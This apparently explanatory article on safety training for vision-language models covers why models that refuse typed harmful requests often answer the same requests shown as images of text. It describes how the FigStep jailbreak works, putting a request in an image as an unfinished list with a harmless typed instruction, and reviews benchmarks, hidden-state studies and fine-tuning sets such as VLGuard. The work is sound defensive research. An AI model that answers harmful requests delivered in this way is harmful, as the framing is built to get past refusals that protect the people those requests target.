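# Training vision-language models to refuse harmful requests shown as images of text

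## Typed requests, rendered requests and the refusal gap

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read receipts and answer questions about charts. Developers train the chat versions to refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware. A user can type a request (a typed request) or show the model a picture of the same words (a rendered request), and a model that refuses the typed request will often answer the rendered one. Researchers have measured this refusal gap since 2023 and have tried to eliminate it through training.

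### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and its layers transform those vectors until the last layer predicts the next token. An image has no entry in the lookup table, so the model needs another way to turn it into vectors.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a three-part design that many open models follow. A vision encoder divides the picture into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. A connector then converts each feature vector into a vector the same length as a word embedding. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the image features and $H_v$ the resulting "visual tokens". The language model processes these in one sequence with the embeddings of the typed words.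 Qwen 2.5 VL, a later model family from Alibaba, works the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its patch vectors as sitting in the context like the embedding of any other token.

LLaVA-1.5, which appears in most of the tests below, uses a two-layer network as its connector. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) also raised the image size to 336 by 336 pixels and added training data for reading text in images. At that size the encoder produces a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 tokens per image, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A ten-word question therefore takes up about a dozen tokens when typed and 576 when rendered, and the patch boundaries don't depend on where words begin and end.

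In LLaVA's first training stage, the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the connector learns, from 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second stage, the connector and the language model both learn from 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures. Both stages aim to teach the model to understand images, and refusal is not among the three kinds of example. Newer models follow the same outline at a much larger scale. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first phase of about 67 billion tokens that updates only the connector, followed by phases of up to a trillion tokens that update the whole model. Developers also deliberately train models to read rendered text. The Qwen team collected 30 million samples for text recognition and synthesised roughly 30 million more in other languages.

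### How a model learns to refuse

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the language model of that name, gives a fairly full account of refusal training for text. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write requests that they expect to draw an unsafe reply, and then write the reply that the model should have given. Training raises the probability of that reply, token by token, by minimising

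$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the written reply and $\theta$ the weights. LLaVA's instruction tuning has the same objective with an image added to $x$. So a developer can, in principle, safety-tune a vision-language model by putting a rendered request in $x$ and a refusal in $y$. Nothing in the mathematics has to change, only the data.

After a few thousand such demonstrations Meta's team switched to learning from preferences. Annotators compared several replies to the same prompt and picked the safest, a separate "reward model" learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed the chat model towards replies with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually abbreviated to DPO, that needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Each training example holds a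 request $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ (here a refusal) and a rejected reply $y_l$ (here a harmful answer), and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer, with both probabilities measured against the frozen copy's. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO also shows the model what to avoid writing.

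Both methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta's team kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety data in steps up to about 100,000 samples. Safety scores improved and average helpfulness scores held steady, but the model refused more harmless requests. On ordinary prompts, the rate of these refusals was only about 0.05%, even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which the team had written to look dangerous but be harmless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training mix for the next generation. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety, and smaller models were harder to train to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. This is relevant to rendered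 requests because much of the research on them uses language models of 7 or 13 billion parameters.

A developer also has to choose which weights to change. A full update changes all the weights of the language model. A low-rank update (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix $M$ and learns a small correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the model computes with $M + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, under 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. *SVIT* (2023) describes both options for a LLaVA-type model. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) used LoRA with LLaVA-1.5, training the connector and the low-rank corrections while keeping the original language model frozen.

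### FigStep

The best-known test of rendered requests is *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023). It puts a harmful request in an image and pairs the image with a harmless typed instruction, so the typed text contains nothing that a safety-trained language model would refuse. The team had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, then checked all 500 by hand. Seven of the topics concern plain misuse or prohibited content: illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. The other three are legal, financial and health advice. The team named the set SafeBench, but it is unrelated to *SafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of 9,200 text, image and audio samples.

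The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, according to a stated judge. The refusal gap is the ASR for rendered requests minus the ASR for typed requests, in percentage points. Gong and colleagues allowed five tries per question and counted a success if any try produced a prohibited reply. They judged the replies themselves, 66,000 across the whole study.

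| Model | Typed ASR | Rendered ASR | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 84.0% | 26.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-1.5-13B | 45.4% | 88.2% | 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, Llama-2-Chat-7B | 23.8% | 82.6% | 58.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna-7B | 50.6% | 68.0% | 17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna-13B | 83.4% | 85.2% | 1.8 |
| CogVLM-Chat-v1.1 | 8.2% | 87.0% | 78.8 |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% | 37.7 |

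The third row is the most informative because the same language model weights handled both the typed and the rendered questions. Llama-2-Chat had been through the safety training described above, and MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector. The model answered 119 of the 500 questions when they were typed and 413 when they were rendered, a gap of 58.8 points. The gap was about 72 points on the seven misuse topics, where Llama-2-Chat reliably refused typed questions and ASR rose from 5.1% to 76.9%. On the three advice topics, ASR rose from 67.3% to 96.0%. Most of the typed "failures" were cases of legal, financial or medical advice, which Llama-2-Chat often gave.

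The other rows are harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues found that CogVLM, which has the largest gap, mostly failed to understand questions without an image. They scored its meaningless replies as harmless, so the gap doesn't show that it refused typed requests well. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B has almost no gap because it answered nearly every request, typed or rendered. With Vicuna-7B, many of the replies to images were meaningless or hallucinated, which lowered its rendered figure. FigStep also rewords the request, so its gap is not purely an effect of the image, though the team's ablations try to separate the two effects. OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which the team tested separately, also answered more often under FigStep than when the questions were typed.

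### MM-SafetyBench

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a second benchmark from the same month, reached a similar result with a different format. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, with three images for each question, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs. In the typographic condition, the image shows only the incriminating key phrase, and the rest of the question is typed, with a reference to the image in place of the phrase. FigStep instead puts the whole request in the image.

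LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 41.0% on the questions without an image and 71.5% in the typographic condition, a gap of 30.5 points; for the 13B version the gap was 27.6 points. The average again combines two very different groups of scenarios. In the five that cover politics and professional advice, the 7B model's ASR on typed questions already averaged 88%, so it had little room to rise. Over the other eight, which include fraud, malware and physical harm, the average rose from about 11% to 55%. For illegal activity alone, it rose from 5.3% to 79.4%. Comparisons of defences by their average ASR over all 13 scenarios therefore depend partly on how often models decline to give financial advice.

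*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the benchmark to 12 languages and renders the translated text as images.

### What moves an attack success rate

A model's ASR depends heavily on how the tester counts successes, including how many tries each request gets. If a model answers a given request with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability that it answers at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. A request that succeeds on 20% of single tries would therefore succeed 67% of the time if the tester counts any answer in five tries as a success.

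Gong and colleagues varied the number of tries on three models. With one try, the attack succeeded on 82% of questions for LLaVA-1.5 and about 60% for MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. With three tries, the rate exceeded 80% for all three models, and with ten it reached 98% for MiniGPT-4. If tries were independent, MiniGPT-4's rate would have been 94% after three tries and nearly 100% after five, but the measured rate after five was 90%. The likely reason is that the model answers some questions almost every time and usually refuses others.

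Extra tries can also widen or narrow the gap. Suppose that every rendered request succeeds 60% of the time on each try. If every typed request succeeds 5% of the time, going from one try to five widens the gap from 55 points to 76. If every typed request succeeds 30% of the time, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 16. A gap measured with five tries is therefore not comparable with one measured with a single try, even on the same questions.

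The crudest way to judge a reply is to search it for refusal phrases and count everything else as an answer. This method would have counted CogVLM's meaningless replies to typed questions as successful attacks, and it can miss a reply that opens with an apology and then complies. Liu and colleagues dealt with the first problem by reporting two numbers for MM-SafetyBench, the ASR, which is the share of replies that engage with the harmful request, and a refusal rate, which is the share that begin by declining. IDEFICS, an open model, scored low on both because it produced text that had nothing to do with the question, and other models looked safe only because they misread the image. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its test of 17 models, separately assessing whether a reply is reliable at all, whether it carries real risk, and how well its refusal is constructed.

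Model judges read the whole reply, but they disagree with people by more than one might like. On 50 of the FigStep questions Gong and colleagues compared their own verdicts with those of an automatic judge from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models:

| Model | Typed, human | Typed, model judge | Rendered, human | Rendered, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32% | 18% | 92% | 72% |
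| MiniGPT-4, Llama-2-Chat | 18% | 12% | 90% | 72% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 8% | 82% | 64% |

The automatic judge gave lower figures everywhere, by 18 to 20 points on rendered requests, and narrowed the gap by 6 to 16 points. Some of this difference comes from disagreement about what the policy prohibits, not from misreading the replies. The team's example of a wrong verdict is a reply that walks the user through drafting a legal contract, which the human graders counted as prohibited and the automatic judge did not. Many readers would agree with the automatic judge. Other teams report better agreement. Three engineers who reviewed MM-SafetyBench replies by hand found GPT-4's judgements about as good as their own. *VLSBench* (2024) replaced GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark and got similar results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Changing the judge therefore does not always matter, but a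 15-point drop between two papers with different judges may not reflect any difference between the models.

### Why equal rates can hide unequal treatment

Even with the tries and the judge fixed, the refusal gap compares two totals, and two totals can match by accident. Here is an invented example. A tester puts 100 harmful requests to a model, once typed and once rendered:

| | Answered when rendered | Refused when rendered |
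|---|---|---|
| **Answered when typed** | 20 | 10 |
| **Refused when typed** | 10 | 60 |

The form of the request changed the outcome for 20 of the 100 requests, even though the typed and rendered ASRs were both 30% and the refusal gap was zero. Ten requests got an answer only when typed, and another ten only when rendered. A user who knew which form worked for each request could get 40 answers instead of 30.

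If $b$ is the number of requests that the model answers only when typed, and $c$ the number that it answers only when rendered, then for $n$ requests the gap is $(c-b)/n$ and the disagreement is $(b+c)/n$. The two published rates are enough to calculate the gap, but calculating the disagreement requires the result for each request in both forms. For MiniGPT-4 on Llama-2-Chat, with totals of 119 and 413 answers out of 500, the model could have treated anywhere from 294 to 468 requests differently in the two forms. Comparing the results request by request would give the exact number. The comparison should also include repeated runs of the typed requests as a control, since most chat models sample their replies at random and may treat the same request differently on two runs. Only disagreement beyond that background level is due to the image.

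Training should make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, whether they are typed or shown as images. A small refusal gap does not establish that it does so. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B had a gap of 1.8 points because it answered almost everything. A model that refused every image containing text would have a rendered ASR of zero, but it would be useless for reading a receipt or a warning label. To rule out both failures, a tester needs harmful and harmless requests in both forms, including harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones in wording and layout.

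## Why refusal of typed text fails to carry over to images of text

Researchers have two main explanations for the refusal gap. The first is that a language model loses part of its refusal training while it learns to process images. The second is that the model extracts enough from the image to answer the request, but its hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes for each token) do not resemble those that lead it to refuse typed text. Both can be true of the same model, but they imply different remedies, so it matters how much of the gap each one explains.

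### Forgetting during visual training

Whether visual training makes a model forget to refuse can be tested without images. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, sent the same typed requests to several vision-language models and to the language models they were built from. They used AdvBench, which has 500 harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as a question about shooting a photo. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

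| Model | AdvBench ASR | Unsafe XSTest questions answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (language model) | 3.28% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, flagged data removed | 5.77% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B (language model) | 0.38% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, flagged data removed | 1.73% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
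| Llama-2-Chat-7B (language model) | 0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

Every vision-language model answered more harmful requests than the language model it came from. On AdvBench, LLaVA answered only about 16 more of the 500 requests than Vicuna-7B did, while MiniGPT-v2 answered about 95 and its language model answered none. The models seem to have become more compliant in general, since they also answered more of the harmless questions that their language models had needlessly refused (last column). One would expect roughly this from training on many questions with helpful answers.

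Some of the training data was also harmful. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training set, including sexual material, insults to religions and prompts written to defeat refusals. Zong and colleagues removed these samples and retrained LLaVA. For the 7B model, this recovered only about a fifth of the loss on AdvBench and a quarter of the loss on unsafe XSTest questions.

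The harmful samples mattered more in low-rank (LoRA) training, where removing them cut the 7B model's attack success rate on AdvBench from 10.62% to 5.96%. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA training learns from a few harmful examples more readily than full fine-tuning does. The classifier probably missed some harmful samples, so the retraining data may not have been entirely clean. The team also cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on even a small amount of text can weaken refusals, and ordinary visual training may do the same.

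Forgetting does occur, at least in these models, but it explains the refusal gap poorly because it also raises the attack success rate for typed requests. It would produce a gap only if visual training weakened refusal more for images of text than for typed text.

MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, an earlier model than MiniGPT-v2, is the clearest counterexample. Its language model kept its original weights, so forgetting cannot explain the gap of almost 59 points that Gong and colleagues measured.

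### The image and the completion framing

FigStep moves a harmful question into an image and rewords it as an unfinished text, with a typed instruction to complete it. Gong and colleagues varied these two changes separately on 50 questions, again allowing five tries per question.

| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4, Llama-2-Chat | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
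| Plain question, rendered | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Completion task, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Completion task, rendered (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The two completion rows contain the same information, so the difference between them (32, 60 and 82 points) is the best estimate here of what the image contributes. But rendering the plain question as an image raised MiniGPT-4's ASR by only 8 points and lowered the other two models' ASR. The completion framing added 28 points for LLaVA and 12 for MiniGPT-4 when typed. If these effects simply added up, FigStep would have scored 28% on LLaVA and 38% on MiniGPT-4. It scored 92% and 90%, so most of its success comes from combining rendering with the completion framing.

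Gong and colleagues think the rendered plain question scored so low because a direct question triggers the model's refusal training more easily than a completion task does. If they are right, LLaVA's refusal training does respond to words in an image, at least when the words form a question, and the simplest form of the representation explanation is wrong. The ASR can't settle this, because a model scores zero whether it refuses or misunderstands the task. When the team showed the models the completion image with no typed instruction, the ASR was 4%, 34% and 0%, which they attributed to the models not understanding what the user wanted. Counting actual refusals for each form of the request would distinguish refusal from misunderstanding.

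CogVLM has trouble with questions that come without an image, so its 82-point difference partly reflects incomprehension and overstates the effect of the image on refusal. MiniGPT-4 gives the cleanest comparison. It answered 15 of the 50 completion tasks when they were typed and 45 when they were rendered as images, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

The typed conditions had no image, so the ablation also doesn't separate the effect of words in an image from the effect of attaching an image. Attaching an image can have a large effect. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of 100 borderline but harmless prompts when typed alone and 63% when the same prompts came with a blank image. Because the blank image increased refusals, this effect is unlikely to explain FigStep's success. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property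 Carries the Jailbreak?*, found that typed harmful requests rarely succeeded on most of their models when accompanied by an unrelated harmless picture. These models are much newer than the ones in the FigStep ablation, but the result suggests that an image helps an attacker only if it contains something relevant to the request.

### Hidden states of rendered requests

Gong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. They had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts to the harmful questions on three topics (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), then took the last-layer hidden state for each prompt. They plotted these states with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups, even with the completion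 framing, but the FigStep versions of the two sets overlapped. The team concluded that the connector correctly conveys an image's meaning to the language model, but that the safety training attached to that meaning does not carry over.

Plots like these are suggestive at best. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and two groups that differ cleanly along one of them can still overlap on a t-SNE plot, where larger differences unrelated to harm may determine the layout. The model also uses its last-layer state to choose the next word. If it is about to begin a helpful reply to both sets of images, their last-layer states will probably look alike, whatever the reason it complies. Another difficulty is that CogVLM's harmful and harmless questions overlapped even when typed. Gong and colleagues suspect that the model's tight coupling of vision and language is responsible.

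Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, avoided the flattening problem. They paired FigStep images with harmless twins, kept the typed instruction identical, and measured how well each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B separated the two sets using the Fisher discriminant ratio,

$$(\mu_s-\mu_u)^\top(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u+\epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_u).$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the mean hidden states for the safe and unsafe sets, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ are their covariance matrices, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The ratio uses every dimension of the hidden states and rises as the means move apart relative to the spread within each set.

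For the FigStep images, the ratio was low across the layers. A typed warning about unsafe requests did not raise it, but a short typed description of the image did. That increase was partly inevitable, because the description puts the harmful words back into the typed text. The low ratio for the images alone is more informative, because the two sets differed only in their rendered words.

Park and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. A common recipe for a refusal direction, meaning a direction in hidden-state space along which a model becomes more likely to refuse, is

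$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

where both means come from typed requests. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states while the model is running pushes it towards refusing. At layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the ASR on SPA-VL, a set of questions about ordinary pictures, from 47% to about 32%. On FigStep it barely worked, with a fall from 59.3% to about 57%. When the team instead pushed each request from its own hidden state towards the typed harmful mean, the FigStep ASR fell to 12–13%.

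Rendered requests may sit in a different region of the space, so a push calibrated on typed text doesn't move them to the region where the model refuses. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the vector from a distant point to the harmful mean can be longer as well as better aimed. The ordinary refusal direction also reduced the FigStep attack success rate, to between 8% and 25%, when the team applied it at the last layer.

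Similar displacement occurs with other visual inputs. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), refusal directions from typed text made models refuse more unsafe pictures, but also more safe ones. Both kinds of picture projected onto the refusal side, and they separated correctly only after the researchers centred the hidden states. For video, *V-DEAL* (2026) reports that harmful footage with a harmless question usually aligned less with the refusal direction than a harmful typed question did. In both cases the hidden states reflect the harmful content, but their position differs from that for harmful typed text. Neither result addresses whether the same holds for images of text.

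### Reading the words without refusing them

The representation explanation depends on the model being able to read the image. Gong and colleagues infer that it can from the replies, which followed the rendered instructions. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this directly in *Seeing the Threat*. LLaVA-1.5 failed to transcribe the words in FigStep-style images, but when they matched each of its 576 visual tokens to the nearest word embedding in the language model's vocabulary, the matches included "illegal" and "organ", which fitted the rendered request. So a model may pick up the gist of a harmful request without being able to transcribe it. This result needs repeating on a larger set, because their illustration is a single image and the transcription failure is a little surprising given that LLaVA-1.5's training included text-reading data.

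Ren and colleagues' FigStep results give mixed support to their conclusion that good text recognition makes models more resistant. Qwen 2.5 VL answered 60% of the requests outright, compared with 48% for LLaVA and 22% for InternVL 2.5. Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 4%, largely because 84% of its replies did not follow the instruction at all. Qwen and InternVL both transcribed the text accurately, so legibility can't explain the difference between them. The most likely cause is how their developers trained them to respond to what they read.

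### Probes and interventions in newer models

More recent experiments suggest that models can register rendered text as harmful. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on hidden states from 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts, using one probe per layer and holding back a fifth of the texts for testing. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to images of harmful text. The probes detected harm in the shallow layers when the images were clear, but only in deeper layers when the text was degraded, so the presence of an image alone doesn't explain the detections.

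The attack success rate on clear images was close to the rate for typed requests, so some part of the hidden state must distinguish harmful from harmless text in both forms. The FigStep plots suggest the opposite for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The two sets of models differ in age, and Song and colleagues also used a different typed instruction and different wording in the images.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so to find out what drives a refusal, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the reply changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, did this for ten models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They first selected neurons whose activity differed between typed harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Then they set one neuron at a time to its average value on harmless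 requests and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. They ran the search twice more with the confirmed neurons held at those values, because backup neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

The search confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total. Fixing all of their activations at their average values on harmless inputs lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful photographs shown with a neutral typed question by 20 points. When Li and colleagues ran the search on photographs instead, they found at most nine neurons in any model, and these had no consistent effect on new images. Refusal of pictures seems to depend partly on mechanisms that the models learned for text.

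This study's evidence on images of text is only behavioural. When the typed question was neutral, the ten models refused 62% to 100% of rendered harmful requests, compared with 10% to 93% of harmful photographs. Even when the typed question was harmless and unrelated to the image, the models refused 11% to 60% of the time if the image contained harmful text, compared with 1% to 6% if there was no image. Li and colleagues think that the models read the words and that this activates the same neurons as typed text. They are probably right, but they report the intervention only for typed requests and photographs. Repeating it on rendered text with a neutral question would test the representation explanation most directly.

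The gap between each model's refusal rates for typed and rendered requests (typed minus rendered) ranged from −5 to 18 points, with a mean of about 5. MiniGPT-4 had a gap of 59 in the original FigStep test. The comparison favours the newer models in some ways. Their typed instruction was neutral and lacked FigStep's completion framing, and the judge counted generic non-answers as refusals. Li and colleagues also kept only the 472 requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed, which excluded less obvious cases. The results still show that recent models can recognise and refuse plainly harmful text in an image, which makes a general failure of representation unlikely.

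### What the explanations imply for training

If forgetting were the main cause, the remedy would be to protect or restore the refusal of typed text. Developers could filter the visual training data, mix typed refusals into it, or freeze the language model, all without using images of harmful requests. The attack success rates for typed and rendered requests should then fall together. However, freezing the language model was not enough in MiniGPT-4.

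If the main cause were that the model represents rendered text differently from typed text, training on typed refusals would lower the typed ASR but leave the rendered ASR mostly unchanged, so the refusal gap could grow. Training would then have to include refusals of rendered harmful requests, or an objective that pulls the hidden states of a rendered request towards those of its typed version. Having the model transcribe the text first should also help, because it would then process the words as ordinary text tokens.

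However, making images of text more similar to typed text can't be the only aim. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) found that models answered rendered requests more often when the image's embedding was closer to that of the typed text, with correlations between distance and attack success rate of −0.71 to −0.93. The distances were measured in a general-purpose embedding, not in the hidden states of the attacked model, and the correlations may mostly reflect how legible the images were. Still, training a model to understand rendered text better without also training it to refuse harmful rendered requests could make it more useful to an attacker.

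The newer results suggest an intermediate case, in which the model already represents the harm in a rendered request but links it only weakly to refusal. If so, a modest number of rendered examples might be enough, since the model would not have to learn from scratch to recognize harmful requests in images. Training on typed safety data might also carry over partly to images, and more so in recent models than in LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4.

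Neither explanation accounts for the completion framing, which nearly doubled LLaVA's attack success rate without any image. A developer who trains only on rendered plain questions may cover a form that LLaVA never answered in the ablation and miss the form it answered 92% of the time. Safety data would also need typed and rendered completion tasks, including harmless ones so that the model does not learn to refuse every unfinished list.

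## Safety fine-tuning datasets and the rendered text they contain

The best-known safety training sets for vision-language models pair photographs, memes and web pictures with typed questions. They don't use the obvious method for teaching a model to refuse rendered requests, which is to show it many of them, each paired with a refusal. When training does include rendered harmful requests, they often come from benchmarks that researchers built as tests.

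### How VLGuard was made

Zong and colleagues showed that LLaVA loses part of its language model's refusal training. They also built VLGuard, which they believe was the first safety training set for vision-language models. They took its 2,000 training images from five existing collections.

| Source | Training images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Alert | 900 | Flickr photographs labelled private or public |
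| Hateful Memes | 500 | Synthetic memes, some with hate speech |
| Harmful Object Dataset | 300 | Weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, blood, insulting gestures |
| Bad Ads | 200 | Clickbait and deceptive advertisements |
| Harmful Political Memes | 100 | Real memes about politics |

GPT-4 with vision labelled every image using the same prompt. It first classified the image as harmful or harmless. If the image was harmful, it assigned a category, wrote an instruction about the image, and then wrote a refusal explaining what was wrong. If the image was harmless, it wrote an ordinary question and its answer, as well as a question that OpenAI's usage policy forbids and a refusal.

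The paper's main count is 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones, which gives 977 + 2 × 1,023 = 3,023 instruction-response pairs. An appendix table swaps the two counts, and its breakdown by category supports the swapped version, which would give 2,977 pairs. On either count, each of the 2,000 images has one refusal, and only the safe images also have a helpful answer. The training data therefore always pairs a harmful image with a refusal, even if the typed instruction is mild.

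Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained a finished model further on VLGuard plus 5,000 random samples of helpfulness data from its original training set. This took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, even when they updated all of the language model's weights. In mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to the original visual training data and repeated that stage from the start. VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2, so it adds almost no training time to a run that a developer already plans to do.

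Both recipes nearly eliminated successful FigStep attacks:

| Model | FigStep ASR before | After post-hoc | After mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 93.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The low-rank (LoRA) versions of both LLaVA models also reached 0.0%. The team generated one reply per question, always choosing the most probable next token, and again searched it for stock refusal phrases. This method handles irrelevant replies poorly, which probably helps explain why their starting figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B is higher than the 84.0% that Gong and colleagues measured with five tries. But the zeros are fairly convincing, because all 500 replies must have contained a refusal phrase.

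It is less clear how much data this result requires. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on subsets of 100 to 2,000 safety samples while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. A small number of samples was enough to make the model refuse plain harmful requests. More samples mainly helped against typed requests that also told the model to begin its reply by agreeing. But the curves cover only typed tests, so they don't show how many samples it takes to lower FigStep's success rate.

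In another experiment, the team trained a model on 500 images, leaving out everything related to privacy. The model still refused all the harmful privacy images in VLGuard's test set. This is evidence that refusal generalises across topics, though the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

### Why the FigStep result is a transfer result

None of VLGuard's five image sources is a set of rendered requests, so as far as its documentation shows, the dataset contains no examples of FigStep's format. Fine-tuning on it still lowered FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) to zero, which is more impressive than if the team had trained on FigStep images, but also harder to explain.

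One possible explanation is that many of VLGuard's images contain text. Memes and advertisements make up 800 of the 2,000 training images, or 40%. In one published example, the image advertises a supposed cure for ringing in the ears, the typed instruction tells the model to follow the advice shown, and the response is a refusal. FigStep similarly uses mild typed text that refers the model to words in an image. The advertisement contains dubious advice rather than a harmful request, but a model could learn from such examples that words in an image can be grounds for refusing.

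VLGuard and FigStep also both derive their categories from the rules of OpenAI and Meta. VLGuard includes refusals of tailored legal, medical and financial advice, which LLaVA often gave even when the question was typed. Some of the improvement on FigStep may therefore come from learning a stricter policy rather than from learning to recognize harmful requests in images of text.

The model may simply have learned to refuse more often. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that teaching LLaVA-1.5 to reject some benign prompts, without any harmful images or text, appeared to make it significantly safer on multimodal tests. VLGuard training did increase refusals of harmless typed questions, but it can't have taught the models to refuse every image, because post-hoc LoRA training of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs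 taken by blind people, from 55.2% to 57.8%. However, VizWiz photographs look nothing like FigStep images, and Zong and colleagues did not test harmless requests in FigStep's layout, so the zeros could also come from a model that refuses any picture consisting of a few lines of text.

The images in VLGuard seem to matter in some way, since a text-only safety set left the FigStep attack success rate at 87.0%. Testing the trained models on harmless FigStep-style images and retraining without the memes and advertisements would help a lot in showing how.

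VLGuard's results also don't measure a refusal gap. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 6.45% of the typed requests in AdvBench and 90.4% of the FigStep images, a difference of 84 points. But the two datasets contain different questions, and 150 of FigStep's 500 are about legal, financial and health advice. When Gong and colleagues gave the same model the same questions in both forms, the gap was 26.6 points. After training, the model answered 6.0% of the unsafe typed questions in XSTest and none of the FigStep images, but these questions also differ, so the results don't show that it had become safer with rendered requests than with typed ones. Running the FigStep questions as typed text before and after training would have measured the gap at both points.

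### SPA-VL

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training set of 93,258 examples for learning from preferences. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, using six keywords for each of 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini models then wrote an easy question, a harder question and a statement about each image. Twelve models supplied replies, and GPT-4 with vision chose the better of two for each question, judging both harmlessness and helpfulness. An automatic judge rated only about half of the questions unsafe, so the dataset also includes many harmless examples.

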